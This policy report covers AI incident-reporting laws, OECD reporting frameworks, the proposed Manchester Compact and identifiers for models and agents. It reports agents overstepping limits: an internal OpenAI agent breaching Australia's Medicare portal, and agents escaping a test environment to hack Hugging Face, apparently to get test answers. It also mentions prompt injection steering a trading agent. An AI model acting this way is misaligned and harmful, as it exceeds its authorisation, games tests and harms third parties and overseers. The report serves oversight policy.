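A fall in share prices does not count towards the $1 billion, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Only the fourth category can apply before anyone has been harmed.

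### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed the aftermath from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

| Australian Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
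| 19 June, about 4 to 5 am | The agent breaches the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | The agency's cybersecurity staff find the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability |

OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare portal. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that, according to the Australian government, the agent had accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records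 or other personal information.

OpenAI's warning reached Australia 83 days after the breach. OpenAI may not have known for up to 54 of those days about the breach, which it found in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It then took at least another 29 days to email the warning. It used an address for tip-offs from the public, where the message stayed for about 36 hours. The prime minister's office, the country's AI Safety Institute and its cybersecurity coordinators learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

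### Which laws applied

SB 53 was the only state law in force at the time. The only evidence of whether it covered the breach is indirect: its wording and California's response to a more serious case that summer. In that case, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to get the test's answers. An official at the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the news site Mission Local.

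Arnold and Llerena had reached a similar but more tentative view in July. They thought the fourth category might apply, since the agents had arguably deceived OpenAI in a test not designed to provoke deception. But the hack caused limited financial loss and no injuries, so it would have been hard to show that it "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

The Medicare breach looks even less likely to qualify. Nobody was injured, and the published timeline describes the agent exploiting a government server but does not describe it deceiving OpenAI. SB 53 therefore probably did not require a report. The New York and Illinois laws use the same definition, so they would probably not have required one either, even if they had been in force.

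The EU AI Act probably did not apply either, but for different reasons. Its duties concern models that a company has placed on the EU market, and it excludes research and testing before release. Its definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Reading program files on an Australian statistics server does not obviously fit any of these.

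The next table shows the deadlines that would have applied if, contrary to this reading, each law had been in force and had covered the breach. They run from 12 August, the latest date on which OpenAI could have discovered the breach.

| Law | In force in June 2026 | Report that OpenAI would have owed |
|---|---|---|
| California | Yes | To the Office of Emergency Services by 27 August |
| New York | No | To the Department of Financial Services by 15 August |
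| Illinois | No | To the Emergency Management Agency and the Attorney General by 15 August |
| EU | Yes | To the AI Office "without undue delay" |

A report to New York would have been due 26 days before OpenAI wrote to Services Australia, but nobody in Australia would have received it. The states' reporting rules do not require a developer to tell the victim. The one exception is that a developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours about any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Under all four laws, Australia would have received the report only if a foreign official had decided to pass it on.

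### Whether two authorities could have matched their reports

If California's Office of Emergency Services and an Australian regulator had each received a report on the breach, they might have disagreed even on its date. The breach happened early on 19 June in Canberra, when it was still 18 June in San Francisco. Information Age dates it to 19 June, and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, dates it to 18 June.

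An official who read both reports would still have matched them easily, because both would have mentioned OpenAI and Medicare. This works for a rare, well-known event, but it would work less well if developers reported hundreds of similar intrusions a year, or if one report left out the victim's name for security reasons. METR, a research organisation that investigated the Hugging Face hack, found that about 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local. Two reports about different agents in that attack could look like reports of two separate incidents.

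The Medicare case raises the same problem on a smaller scale. A single agent targeted two Australian agencies on the same morning. If both agencies had filed reports, Australia would have received two and OpenAI's regulator might have received one. None of the four laws has a rule for counting them. The AI Incident Database lists the breach as incident 1707, a number that officials in different countries could quote. But the database depends largely on public information, so it could not have numbered an incident that was still secret.

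Double counting will be a risk in the states' published figures too. California must produce an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information on incidents from January 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois from 2029. If a developer reports one incident to all three states, each may include it in its total, and a reader who adds the totals together will then count it three times. Derivatives repositories had the same problem before they had common transaction codes, but their regulators could go back to the individual records.

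### Europe's register of technology suppliers

EU financial rules show what a reporting system with company codes can do for AI. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers and make it available to supervisors. Supervisors want to use these registers to find suppliers whose failure would disrupt many firms at once, much as they could use the pooled table of bank exposures to find Firm X.

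Each financial firm identifies itself by its LEI. The European supervisory authorities also wanted the LEI to be the only code for corporate suppliers, but in 2024 the Commission rejected their draft and insisted on accepting the European Unique Identifier (EUID) as well. The EUID combines a country code with a company's number in its national business register, and it costs the company nothing extra. The supervisors replied that a second code would make the data harder to process. The final rules allow either code, though American companies have no EUID and need an LEI. One bank can therefore list an Irish supplier by its LEI while another lists the same supplier by its EUID, so supervisors need a mapping between the two codes to add up the contracts.

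The supervisors held a trial with more than 1,000 financial firms in 2024, before the duty took effect. Of the almost 1,000 registers they analysed, only 6.5 percent passed all 116 data quality checks. Half of the rest failed fewer than five. These were first attempts by volunteers, so the registers that firms have filed since then may well be better. But most of these firms could not produce an error-free list of their suppliers, even though they were supervised companies with their own LEIs and compliance staff.

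In November 2025 the supervisors used the registers to designate 19 technology suppliers, including some AI developers, as critical to European finance. The list included Google's cloud business, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, which all sell access to AI models, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The registers are confidential, so outsiders cannot see how many banks name either company as a supplier.

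The register would also miss many uses of AI. Suppose a bank buys a fraud-detection tool from an Irish software company, which builds it on a model from an American developer. The bank lists the Irish company, but it has to list only those subcontractors that effectively underpin a service supporting one of its critical or important functions. The standard list of service types includes data analysis and cloud software but has no category for AI models, and the register has no field for the model a service uses. If that model were faulty, a supervisor could look up who had contracts with its developer but could not get a list of the banks that relied on it.

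DORA also requires financial firms to report major technology incidents that affect them, and a firm must send the first notice within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident. Such a rule sends the report to the victim's own supervisor. But it works only if the victim notices the incident, and Services Australia first heard of the breach from OpenAI.

### Objections from industry and the replies

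AI companies and their supporters object to reporting the same events several times. When New York passed its law, the Center for Data Innovation (2026) argued that the result would be "more friction, not more coherence". The Carnegie Endowment (2026) replied that New York's law "harmonizes directly with existing rules". Both arguments have some support in the current laws. The definitions of an incident and the items in a report are nearly identical, so a developer could send the same description to California, New York and Illinois. But the deadlines differ, New York and Illinois require a filed statement that California does not, and no state accepts a report made to another state in place of its own.

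If the federal government adopts rules at least as strict as a state's, the state can designate them, and developers can then comply with the federal rules instead. Illinois also requires the federal rules to include independent audits, a condition that Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* confirms is in the signed law. Federal rules without audits could therefore replace the reports developers send to California and New York, but not the one to Illinois. New York would still require a copy of each federal report. The California law and the Illinois bill have no such clause, so those states could be left without the information.

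A second objection is that reports could expose trade secrets or weaken security, for example by describing an unreleased model to competitors or showing attackers how an agent escaped its controls. All three states therefore exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. They also allow or require officials to weigh these risks before sharing a report. Illinois will let a developer require its outside auditors to read documents on the developer's premises and take only limited notes.

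This secrecy makes it hard to tell whether the laws work. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". If the state's first annual report shows no incidents, readers will not know whether none occurred, the definition excluded those that did, or developers failed to report them.

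OpenAI opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the Hugging Face hack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company also said the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting unintended behaviour by AI (quoted in Citizen Digital, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*). Tyler Johnston, who runs the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that legislators should expand the existing laws because voluntary disclosure "has its limits". A spokesperson for California's Office of Emergency Services defended SB 53's narrow scope, telling Mission Local that the state had not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

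Arnold and Llerena would require reports on a wider range of events but allow more time to report those that need no emergency response. They also want agencies to have the power to investigate, because officials often don't know what to ask until after an incident. In their view, most of the effort goes into producing a report, so governments waste that effort if one agency keeps the report to itself.

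The state laws differ in what they allow agencies to share. New York may share both incident reports and the summaries of risks from internal use. The California and Illinois provisions on sharing cover incident reports but do not mention those summaries. The summaries matter because the most capable models are often ones that a developer has not yet released. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential AI reports over a platform that financial regulators already use. New York is well placed to try this because its AI office is part of its financial regulator.

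In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects many governments to want incident reports when models cause serious harm within their borders. The sharing provisions in California's and Illinois's laws list only American recipients, so neither state could use them to send a report directly to the Australian government, for example. The phrase "other governmental entities" in New York's law might be broad enough to include a foreign government, but the law does not say so. According to Arnold and Llerena, Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information with countries outside the EU with which they have confidentiality agreements.

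## International collection of reports on AI

Incident reports made under the four AI laws do not go to any international body. The closest thing to an international collection is a voluntary questionnaire that the OECD runs for the G7, a group of seven large democracies. Companies use it to describe how they manage the risks of AI, and the OECD publishes their answers.

### The OECD's questionnaire for AI companies

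The G7 governments started the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023 and adopted a voluntary code of conduct for developers that December. They wanted a way to monitor whether companies followed the code, so the OECD opened a questionnaire for them in February 2025. The first version, *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, had 39 questions.

| Section | Questions | Example of a topic |
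|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 8 | How the company classifies AI risks |
| Managing risks and security | 8 | How it protects unreleased models |
| Public documentation | 5 | Whether it publishes test results |
| Governance and incidents | 8 | How it shares information about incidents |
| Labelling AI content | 2 | Whether it uses watermarks |
| Safety research | 4 | What research it pays for |
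| Benefits to society | 4 | Whether it supports digital education |

Several questions cover a company's procedures for handling incidents, but the OECD did not ask how many incidents the company had or what happened in them. A developer could therefore answer all 39 questions without mentioning a breach like the one at Medicare.

By the end of November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports, 25 from 2025 and 35 from October and November 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and a preparatory school in South Korea reported in both rounds, and the company that runs the Paris metro joined in the second. Meta, xAI and the French developer Mistral have never reported, and neither has any Chinese developer. To report, a company must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that has signed up to the OECD's recommendation on AI. China appears to meet none of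 these conditions.

The second round was larger mainly because French organisations published ten reports, up from none. France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and hosted the launch of the new version, so encouragement from the French government may have helped. The number of American reports stayed at seven. According to OECD (2026), more than 50 organisations pledged in May to use the new version, but only about 20 of them had published a report by the end of November. Mistral and Amazon were among those that had not.

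Most of the questions are open-ended, so the answers are hard to compare. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported on 15 April 2025, and the first question was how they define and classify AI risks. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) states that the company "tracks several risk categories and classifies the levels of capability and post-mitigation risk", then continues for about 300 words and lists eight areas of concern. Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers in one sentence, which begins "Please see the 'Risk Identification' section of our Transparency Hub".

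Anthropic's website may well have contained as much detail as OpenAI's answer, but readers have to look for it there, and Anthropic can change the website without changing its report. Both companies answered yes to the only pure yes-or-no question, on whether they use incident reports to identify risks, so those answers do not distinguish them either.

Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, found similar problems in the first 24 reports, which ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten also gave details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about its models. The organisations described their safety tests but rarely gave error rates or scores. Most did not clearly separate current practices from planned ones.

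Stricter questions would make the reports more useful but might discourage companies from taking part. Bogen and colleagues found that open questions let very different organisations take part, and that reporting helped some companies find gaps and clarify who was responsible for what. They recommended a mix of structured and open questions, some figures, and a statement of which parts an outsider had audited. They noted that companies may resist easier comparison if it would expose their weaknesses.

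Version 2.0 of the OECD's reporting framework, which opened in May 2026, separates model developers from companies that build applications and those that only use AI, so that each can focus on the questions relevant to it. But the OECD still does not ask which risks a company faces or which safeguard addresses which risk, according to *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of the safeguards that large companies report.

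Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check that an organisation is in an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links, but they do not check whether its answers are true. They may delist an organisation that acts contrary to its report, but someone would first have to discover the contradiction. The OECD's *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework* estimates that a report takes three to four hours, which is manageable for a school but very little time for a company with dozens of models.

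### A common form for incidents

The OECD has a separate standard for reports on individual incidents. *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* gives governments a shared list of details to record and leaves each country free to decide how to respond. The OECD collected 88 possible criteria from sources such as the AI Incident Database and its own portal on product recalls, then cut them to 29. Seven of these are mandatory, including a description of the incident.

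A short mandatory list is easier for governments to accept, but two complete reports may have only its seven items in common. The framework is also optional, and a developer that does only what the American state laws require can leave out most of what the OECD recommends.

Public databases of AI incidents do not share a common reporting form, which makes their totals hard to compare. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compared two that accept reports from anyone. On 5 May 2024, AIAAIC had 905 incidents and the AI Incident Database had 657. AIAAIC includes controversies about AI, whereas the AI Incident Database covers harms and near harms, and the two record different details. The totals alone therefore do not show whether the AI Incident Database missed harmful events or AIAAIC included more controversies.

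Even with a common form, governments would have to agree on which events to report. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its agents had written about 18,000 posts on a disused German-language wiki. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, the EU code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but this episode does not clearly fit either category. OpenAI had treated it as misalignment, meaning behaviour its developer did not intend.

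### The proposed Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement on AI that would include reporting. Britain hopes to conclude this "Manchester Compact" during its G20 presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and intervene.
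- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second aim covers the same ground as the national reporting laws, but it leaves most of the details open.

| Detail | What Britain has proposed |
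|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers, with no threshold for size or computing power |
| What counts as an incident | No definition |
| Deadline | "Quick", with no number of hours or days |
| Who receives incident reports | No named authority |
| Legal force | No indication whether the compact would be binding |
| Codes for developers, models or incidents | No mention |

Some of these gaps may close soon. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, where the United States will hand over the presidency. The leaders' summit will be in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026). Burnham told MPs that the four aims were the start of a conversation, and said that Britain did not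 have an approach "that everyone must adopt". The independent experts could work inside AI companies, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain will seek this agreement before it introduces its own AI law. This order could avoid a problem seen in finance, where each country first wrote its own rules for derivatives reports and regulators then spent years making the data compatible. But acting first can also help, as when the US derivatives regulator's temporary company code gave firms a reason to take part before the global system was ready. Without a law, Britain also cannot compel developers to file the reports it wants other countries to demand.

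In September 2026 the G20's members backed its most recent agreement on AI, an American initiative called *The AI Prosperity Compact* (G20, 2026), which presents AI as a source of productivity and growth. One of the accompanying objectives (G20, 2026) encourages governments to share information voluntarily about training workers and adopting AI. Under the Manchester Compact, by contrast, the same governments would be asked to support the disclosure of risks and failures.

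### Proposals for a standing body

An Inter-Agency Group coordinates the DGI, and the LEI has the ROC and GLEIF. A permanent system of AI reports would also need someone to maintain the definitions and follow up missing reports. Three proposals from 2023 differ considerably on what an international body would do.

Ian Bremmer, a political scientist, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proposed a Geotechnology Stability Board in the *Foreign Affairs* article *The AI Power Paradox*. The board, modelled on the FSB, would bring together national regulators and international standard-setters to contain disruptions from AI. One purpose was to stop technology companies from exploiting differences between countries' rules. It would be relatively easy to set up because governments would keep their legal powers. Like the FSB, it would depend on its members to turn its standards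 into law.

*International Governance of Civilian AI*, by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes an international organisation that would certify jurisdictions whose AI rules and enforcement met a common standard. Each jurisdiction would continue to supervise its own companies. Certified jurisdictions could refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified ones. These import restrictions would resemble the EU's "no LEI, no trade" rule, which reached companies abroad by restricting their access to European brokers.

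Certification would give governments a stronger incentive than a coloured dashboard does. It could also require a developer's home country to pass incident reports to the country where the damage occurred, which no law required in the Medicare case. But the threat works only if the certified countries can do without the uncertified ones. If the United States stayed out, few governments would be willing to give up American AI.

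The third proposal, *Towards AI Transparency and Accountability* (2023), is more technical. It calls for national AI offices to administer their own countries' rules and a Global AI Technical Foundation to maintain a common data model and other technical standards "independent of any jurisdiction's policies". The paper cites finance as a field where similar projects have succeeded. GLEIF has a comparable role in the LEI system, and its experience suggests that such a foundation could produce a usable standard but couldn't make companies use it.

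### How far the comparison with finance holds

The financial cases show that countries can adopt common standards without a treaty. The LEI spread through national laws, while the DGI relied on peer pressure among finance ministers and had more modest results. By this comparison, the OECD's questionnaire and incident framework are where the LEI was in 2012, when a standard existed but few laws required it.

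One objection is that the financial authorities already had power over the firms they needed data from. Central banks could order banks to supply the better statistics the G20 asked for, whereas many governments have no agency that can demand anything from an AI developer. The new laws weaken this objection by allowing the EU and three American states to require incident reports. A common standard could build on those powers, although the laws' narrow definitions would still exclude many events.

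The leading AI developers are also few, and most are in the United States and China. The International Data Hub could operate without China, but an international collection of AI reports without either country would miss a large share of the most capable models. EU law partly addresses this because it applies to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. This gives the EU some influence over foreign developers, but not over models they use only internally.

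Another difference is that governments treat advanced AI as a source of military and economic power, so they may fear that reporting a dangerous capability would help a competitor. Turobov (2025) offers some evidence against this in *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*. He found no language of competition, race or rivalry in the AI governance passages of 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024. This shows that the members can negotiate common texts on AI. It is weaker evidence that they would share secrets, because diplomats usually leave disputes out of joint statements. Financial authorities also restricted foreign access to their derivatives data, even among allies.

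Opposition may come from Washington as well as Beijing. The United States had rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control", according to the Deccan Herald's report on the November 2025 G20 summit, where India called for a global compact on AI. A reporting standard that national regulators enforce would fit that position better than a powerful world agency would.

There is little evidence of China's position. China backed the American compact in September 2026, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). The same week, a social media account affiliated with the Chinese state broadcaster accused the United States of using safety boundaries to assert control over AI, and singled out Anthropic. In July 2025, China proposed its own World AI Cooperation Organization, so it does not oppose international bodies on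 principle. None of this shows whether it would accept incident reports. In finance, China took part in the DGI's published statistics but not, as of October 2021, in the confidential Hub, so it might find published AI statistics easier to accept than an exchange of reports on named companies.

### The objection from speed

AI may change too quickly for this kind of standard-setting. METR reported in November 2026 that the length of the tasks AI models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. It measures length by the time a skilled person would need, and counts tasks that a model completes half the time. The best public models had reached 27 hours. If the trend continued for the 12 months between Burnham's announcement and the Manchester summit, the figure would grow about tenfold:

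$$27 \times 2^{12/3.6} \approx 270 \text{ hours}$$

That is nearly seven working weeks. The trend may not last, and longer tasks do not translate directly into greater danger. Still, G20 leaders agreed on derivatives reporting in 2009, and the EU's revised rules with the common codes took effect only in 2024. If a definition of an AI incident also took 15 years to agree, it would describe systems that nobody used any more.

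The developer's name, the date, the affected organisation and a contact person will remain useful parts of a standard whatever models can do, but thresholds for computing power and lists of dangerous capabilities need frequent revision. The OECD's first questionnaire did not mention AI agents. Version 2.0, which covers them, opened less than 16 months later, three weeks before an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal. Governments could settle the stable items first and let a technical committee update the rest, although companies would then have to keep changing their reports.

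The main reason to expect faster progress than in finance is that AI has few developers. The LEI system had to enrol millions of companies, many of which had no interest in it, while reports from a few dozen developers would cover most advanced AI models. The closest financial precedent is the Senior Supervisors Group's survey of large banks' exposures, which began within months of Lehman's failure and involved a few large firms over which the supervisors already had authority. But the Hub that took over the survey needed years to add full balance sheets, so a small group does not guarantee quick agreement on detailed data.

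This advantage also depends on who has to report. Developers do not always know what happens after a customer builds a model into a product, and hospitals, banks or public agencies may be the first to notice harm. If they had to report too, the number of reporters could rise from dozens to many thousands. If only developers report, each missing company matters more, and other reports cannot fill the large gap in a collection without Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies.

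Having so few reporters also makes confidentiality harder to protect. If a country has two frontier developers and publishes a total of five incidents for the year, a developer that reported two of them knows that its competitor reported the other three. Bank statistics usually combine enough firms to prevent this, but an international body for AI might have to merge several countries' figures before publishing them, or persuade developers to be named.

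## Identifying AI models, agents and computing capacity

The LEI could identify the developer in an AI incident report. To tell whether two reports describe the same system, an official may also need to identify the model, the agent that acted and the computers they ran on. No identifier for any of these has the worldwide acceptance that the LEI has for companies.

Legal entities are easier to identify than AI models because a state has already recorded most of them. A company comes into existence when a business register adds it, and the register later records its changes of name, mergers and closure. An LEI issuer mostly checks an application against that record. No authority routinely records the creation of a model, which happens when a training run ends and a computer saves a file, or decides how much someone can change a model before it becomes a different one.

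### Registries, version numbers and fingerprints

A registry would give each model a number, as LEI issuers do for companies, and could link it to the developer, the release date and the training compute. The European Commission's list of models above the EU threshold is a small example. Since 2023, China has required companies to file many generative AI services with its internet regulator, which publishes lists of them. Those lists cover services for the public, so they leave out models that companies use only internally. A registry also depends on someone registering each model.

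Version numbers need no authority to issue them, but developers choose them and may not change them every time the model changes. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) notes that OpenAI had occasionally released new versions of GPT-4. As of April 2024, it had not updated GPT-4's system card, the document that describes a model and its safety tests, since the first release. An official could not have identified the version involved from an incident report that named only "GPT-4".

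A fingerprint, or hash, is a short string that a standard formula computes from the file itself, whatever the file's size. Even the slightest change to the file produces a completely different string. Under the common formula SHA-256, the fingerprint of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) proposes that an agent's ID include the software version and a fingerprint of its model's parameters.

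Anyone who has the file can calculate its fingerprint without applying or paying a fee. But the fingerprint does not identify the model unless a register matches it to a name. Outsiders cannot calculate the fingerprint if the developer keeps the model's weights secret, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with their leading models, so they would have to trust the developer or an auditor. A customer who sends a question over the internet also could not tell whether the answer came from the model with that fingerprint.

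### A copied and altered model

Open-weight models are the hardest to identify, because anyone can download and change them. Suppose a developer called Larch publishes the weights of its model Larch 2, and a registry records the model's number and fingerprint. Other people then change the model step by step.

| Step | Name and version | Registry number | Fingerprint of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
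| A user copies the files to another website | Survives | Survives if the user copies the documentation | Survives |
| The user renames the model "Oak 1" | Lost | An official can find it from the fingerprint | Survives |
| Someone rounds the weights so that the model fits on a laptop | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Someone fine-tunes the model, training it further on new data | Lost | Lost | Lost |

The fingerprint works well against renaming, but it fails at the third step, rounding, even though the rounded model may behave almost exactly like the original. Saving the same weights in a different file format would also change a fingerprint of the file, so a registry would need a rule for calculating the fingerprint from the weights themselves.

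After Oak 1 is fine-tuned, only a declared link connects the new version to Larch. Chan and colleagues suggest giving a fine-tuned system a new identifier that points to the old one. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can add the link automatically, because it knows which model the customer started with. When someone fine-tunes Oak 1 on their own computers, the link depends on voluntary disclosure, and a person who wanted to remove the model's safeguards has good reason not to disclose it. LEI parent data have a similar weakness.

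Researchers are also working on ways to recognise a model from patterns in its weights, even after further training. In *Why AI Agents Need Verifiable Organizational Identity*, GLEIF's chief executive, Kech (2026), called this research promising but not yet in production.

The law may also draw the line between two models in a different place from the fingerprint. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If Larch 2 took $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train and the fine-tuning took $10^{24}$, the ratio is far below a third:

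$$\frac{10^{24}}{3 \times 10^{25}} \approx 0.03$$

The fine-tuned model would have a new fingerprint, but the company that fine-tuned it would probably not count as the provider of a new model.

### Identifiers for running agents

One model can run as thousands of agents at once, for different users and with different instructions. Chan and colleagues therefore proposed identifiers for instances, where an instance is roughly one chat session or one agent working for one user. Each identifier would have one part for the system and another for the instance. It could link to a system card, a list of past incidents and the identifiers of any agents that created the instance or that the instance created.

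The paper describes a user who sets up an agent to make scam phone calls. The agent creates sub-agents through several AI companies, and each sub-agent gives its ID to the telephone company. When a victim complains, the police look up the ID in the call records, follow the link to the original agent and ask the company that runs it for the user's name. The paper acknowledges that the police might get the same result more slowly by tracing internet addresses, and that the scammer could choose AI companies that do not issue IDs.

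Linked IDs would also help with the counting problem in the Hugging Face hack. If two authorities had reports about different agents, the IDs could reveal a shared ancestor and so show that both reports belonged to the same incident. But a rule that agents must identify themselves would not have kept out the agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal, because it got in through a vulnerability. An ID in OpenAI's logs could still have helped investigators work out afterwards which agent had done what.

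A recipient also has to know that an ID is genuine and belongs to the agent presenting it. Signatures can expose a forged or altered ID, but an attacker could still attach another agent's genuine ID to their own agent. Chan and colleagues suggest binding the ID to each of the agent's outputs to prevent this.

An agent has no face or fingerprint to compare with a stored record, so checking its identity differs from checking a person's. According to *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the technology, standards groups mostly treat agents as running software and issue them digital certificates. For contact between companies, Google's A2A protocol has each agent publish an "Agent Card" listing its name, internet address and skills. The card is useful for finding an agent, but its contents are the publisher's own claims.

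*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an agent's ID from identity binding and certification. Identity binding links an agent to a person or company that can be held responsible for it, which matters because agents "are not legal entities" and nobody can sue one. Certification adds claims about the agent, such as which tools it can use or how it handles sensitive data.

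Certificates can be misleading. The same paper gives the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them. Research from 2009 found that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without, perhaps because dubious sites had the most to gain from being certified.

*AgentDID* (2026) proposes signed credentials that contain an agent's test results. Its example credential lists a benchmark score of 0.785 out of 1 and a fingerprint of the test data that begins with e3b0c44, as the SHA-256 fingerprint of an empty file does. The fingerprint is presumably a placeholder, but if an issuer signed the credential by mistake, the signature would still pass every check.

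### The verifiable LEI

GLEIF's verifiable LEI (vLEI) is a digitally signed credential meant to show who is behind an agent. The signer creates the signature with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A vLEI holder has to prove control of a secret key. An ordinary LEI proves nothing about the person who quotes it, because the code is public and a fraudster can copy it into an email.

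GLEIF's *verifiable LEI (vLEI) Ecosystem Governance Framework Primary Document* (2026) sets out a chain of credentials:

1. GLEIF issues a credential to an organisation that it has qualified as a vLEI issuer.
2. The vLEI issuer gives the company a credential that contains its LEI.
3. On the company's instructions, the issuer gives a credential to a person with an official role, such as the chief financial officer. For other roles, the company can issue the credential itself.

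These rules define the roles for people, so an AI agent needs a fourth link. GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026), a working paper that does not represent the foundation's official position, proposes an Agent Mandate Credential. The officer would issue this credential to the agent and specify which kinds of action the agent may take, its spending limit, the permitted counterparties and an expiry date.

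Suppose a chief financial officer allows an agent to exchange currencies in amounts of up to $5 million until the end of the year. The agent sends the bank an instruction to exchange $4 million, along with the chain of credentials. The bank can check that:

- every signature in the chain is valid, back to GLEIF
- nobody has revoked the mandate
- the amount, the date and the type of transaction fall within the mandate

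GLEIF's rules also require that the LEI in the chain has not lapsed. If all the checks succeed, the bank knows which company the agent acts for and who authorised it. The agent never needs the company's bank password.

The bank does not learn whether the transaction makes sense. If someone hides instructions in a web page and tricks the agent into making a bad trade, the trade can still fall within the mandate. Limits on amounts and counterparties would reduce the damage but not make the agent more reliable.

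The bank also cannot be sure it is dealing with the software the officer approved, because the company may have changed the agent's model, tools or instructions since then. GLEIF lists this as an open problem, as nobody has yet connected the credential to proof of what software is running during the transaction.

Total limits are harder to check than limits on single transactions. Suppose the mandate allows $10 million a day, and the agent sends instructions for $6 million to each of two banks. Each bank sees an amount within the limit, but the total is $12 million. Supervisors who saw only their own banks' exposures had the same difficulty with Firm X. The banks would need a shared, current record of how much of the mandate the agent had already used.

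Other parts of the proposal are unfinished. Nobody has defined the credential's exact fields or the standard connection through which banks would check it. GLEIF has not settled whether an agent could pass part of its authority to a sub-agent. Courts may also differ on whether an officer's advance permission is enough human involvement to bind the company.

### Uptake of the vLEI

GLEIF's *Get a vLEI* lists nine qualified issuers. The first qualified in December 2022, the second more than two years later, and six more followed in 2025. The latest, TrustAsia, qualified in October 2026. According to Asset Servicing Times' *GLEIF qualifies TrustAsia as vLEI Issuer*, the company plans to explore using vLEIs in signed documents and in labels that show where digital content came from.

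A count of issuers does not show how many companies hold a vLEI. The chair's and chief executive's statements in GLEIF's annual report for 2025 mention new issuers and 110 entries in a programming competition, but do not give the number of credentials.

The evidence for use with agents comes mainly from prototypes. Kech describes Agent-Anchor, a runner-up in the competition, which lets a customer check during a call whether a voice agent belongs to the company it names. He acknowledges it is "a prototype, not a deployed product". GLEIF has also tested the vLEI with the BIS in a project on cross-border finance, and says reusable credentials could spare small businesses repeated identity checks (Biometric Update's *GLEIF, BIS test vLEI as trust layer for cross-border open finance*).

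GLEIF has a financial interest in the adoption of the vLEI, since every vLEI requires a current LEI. Its goals for 2025 included making the vLEI "the prominent protocol" for organisations' credentials. Kech argues that companies should adopt the vLEI now because research on identifying models is not ready. But that research addresses a different question, so its slow progress gives companies little reason to choose the vLEI over other ways to prove who an agent works for.

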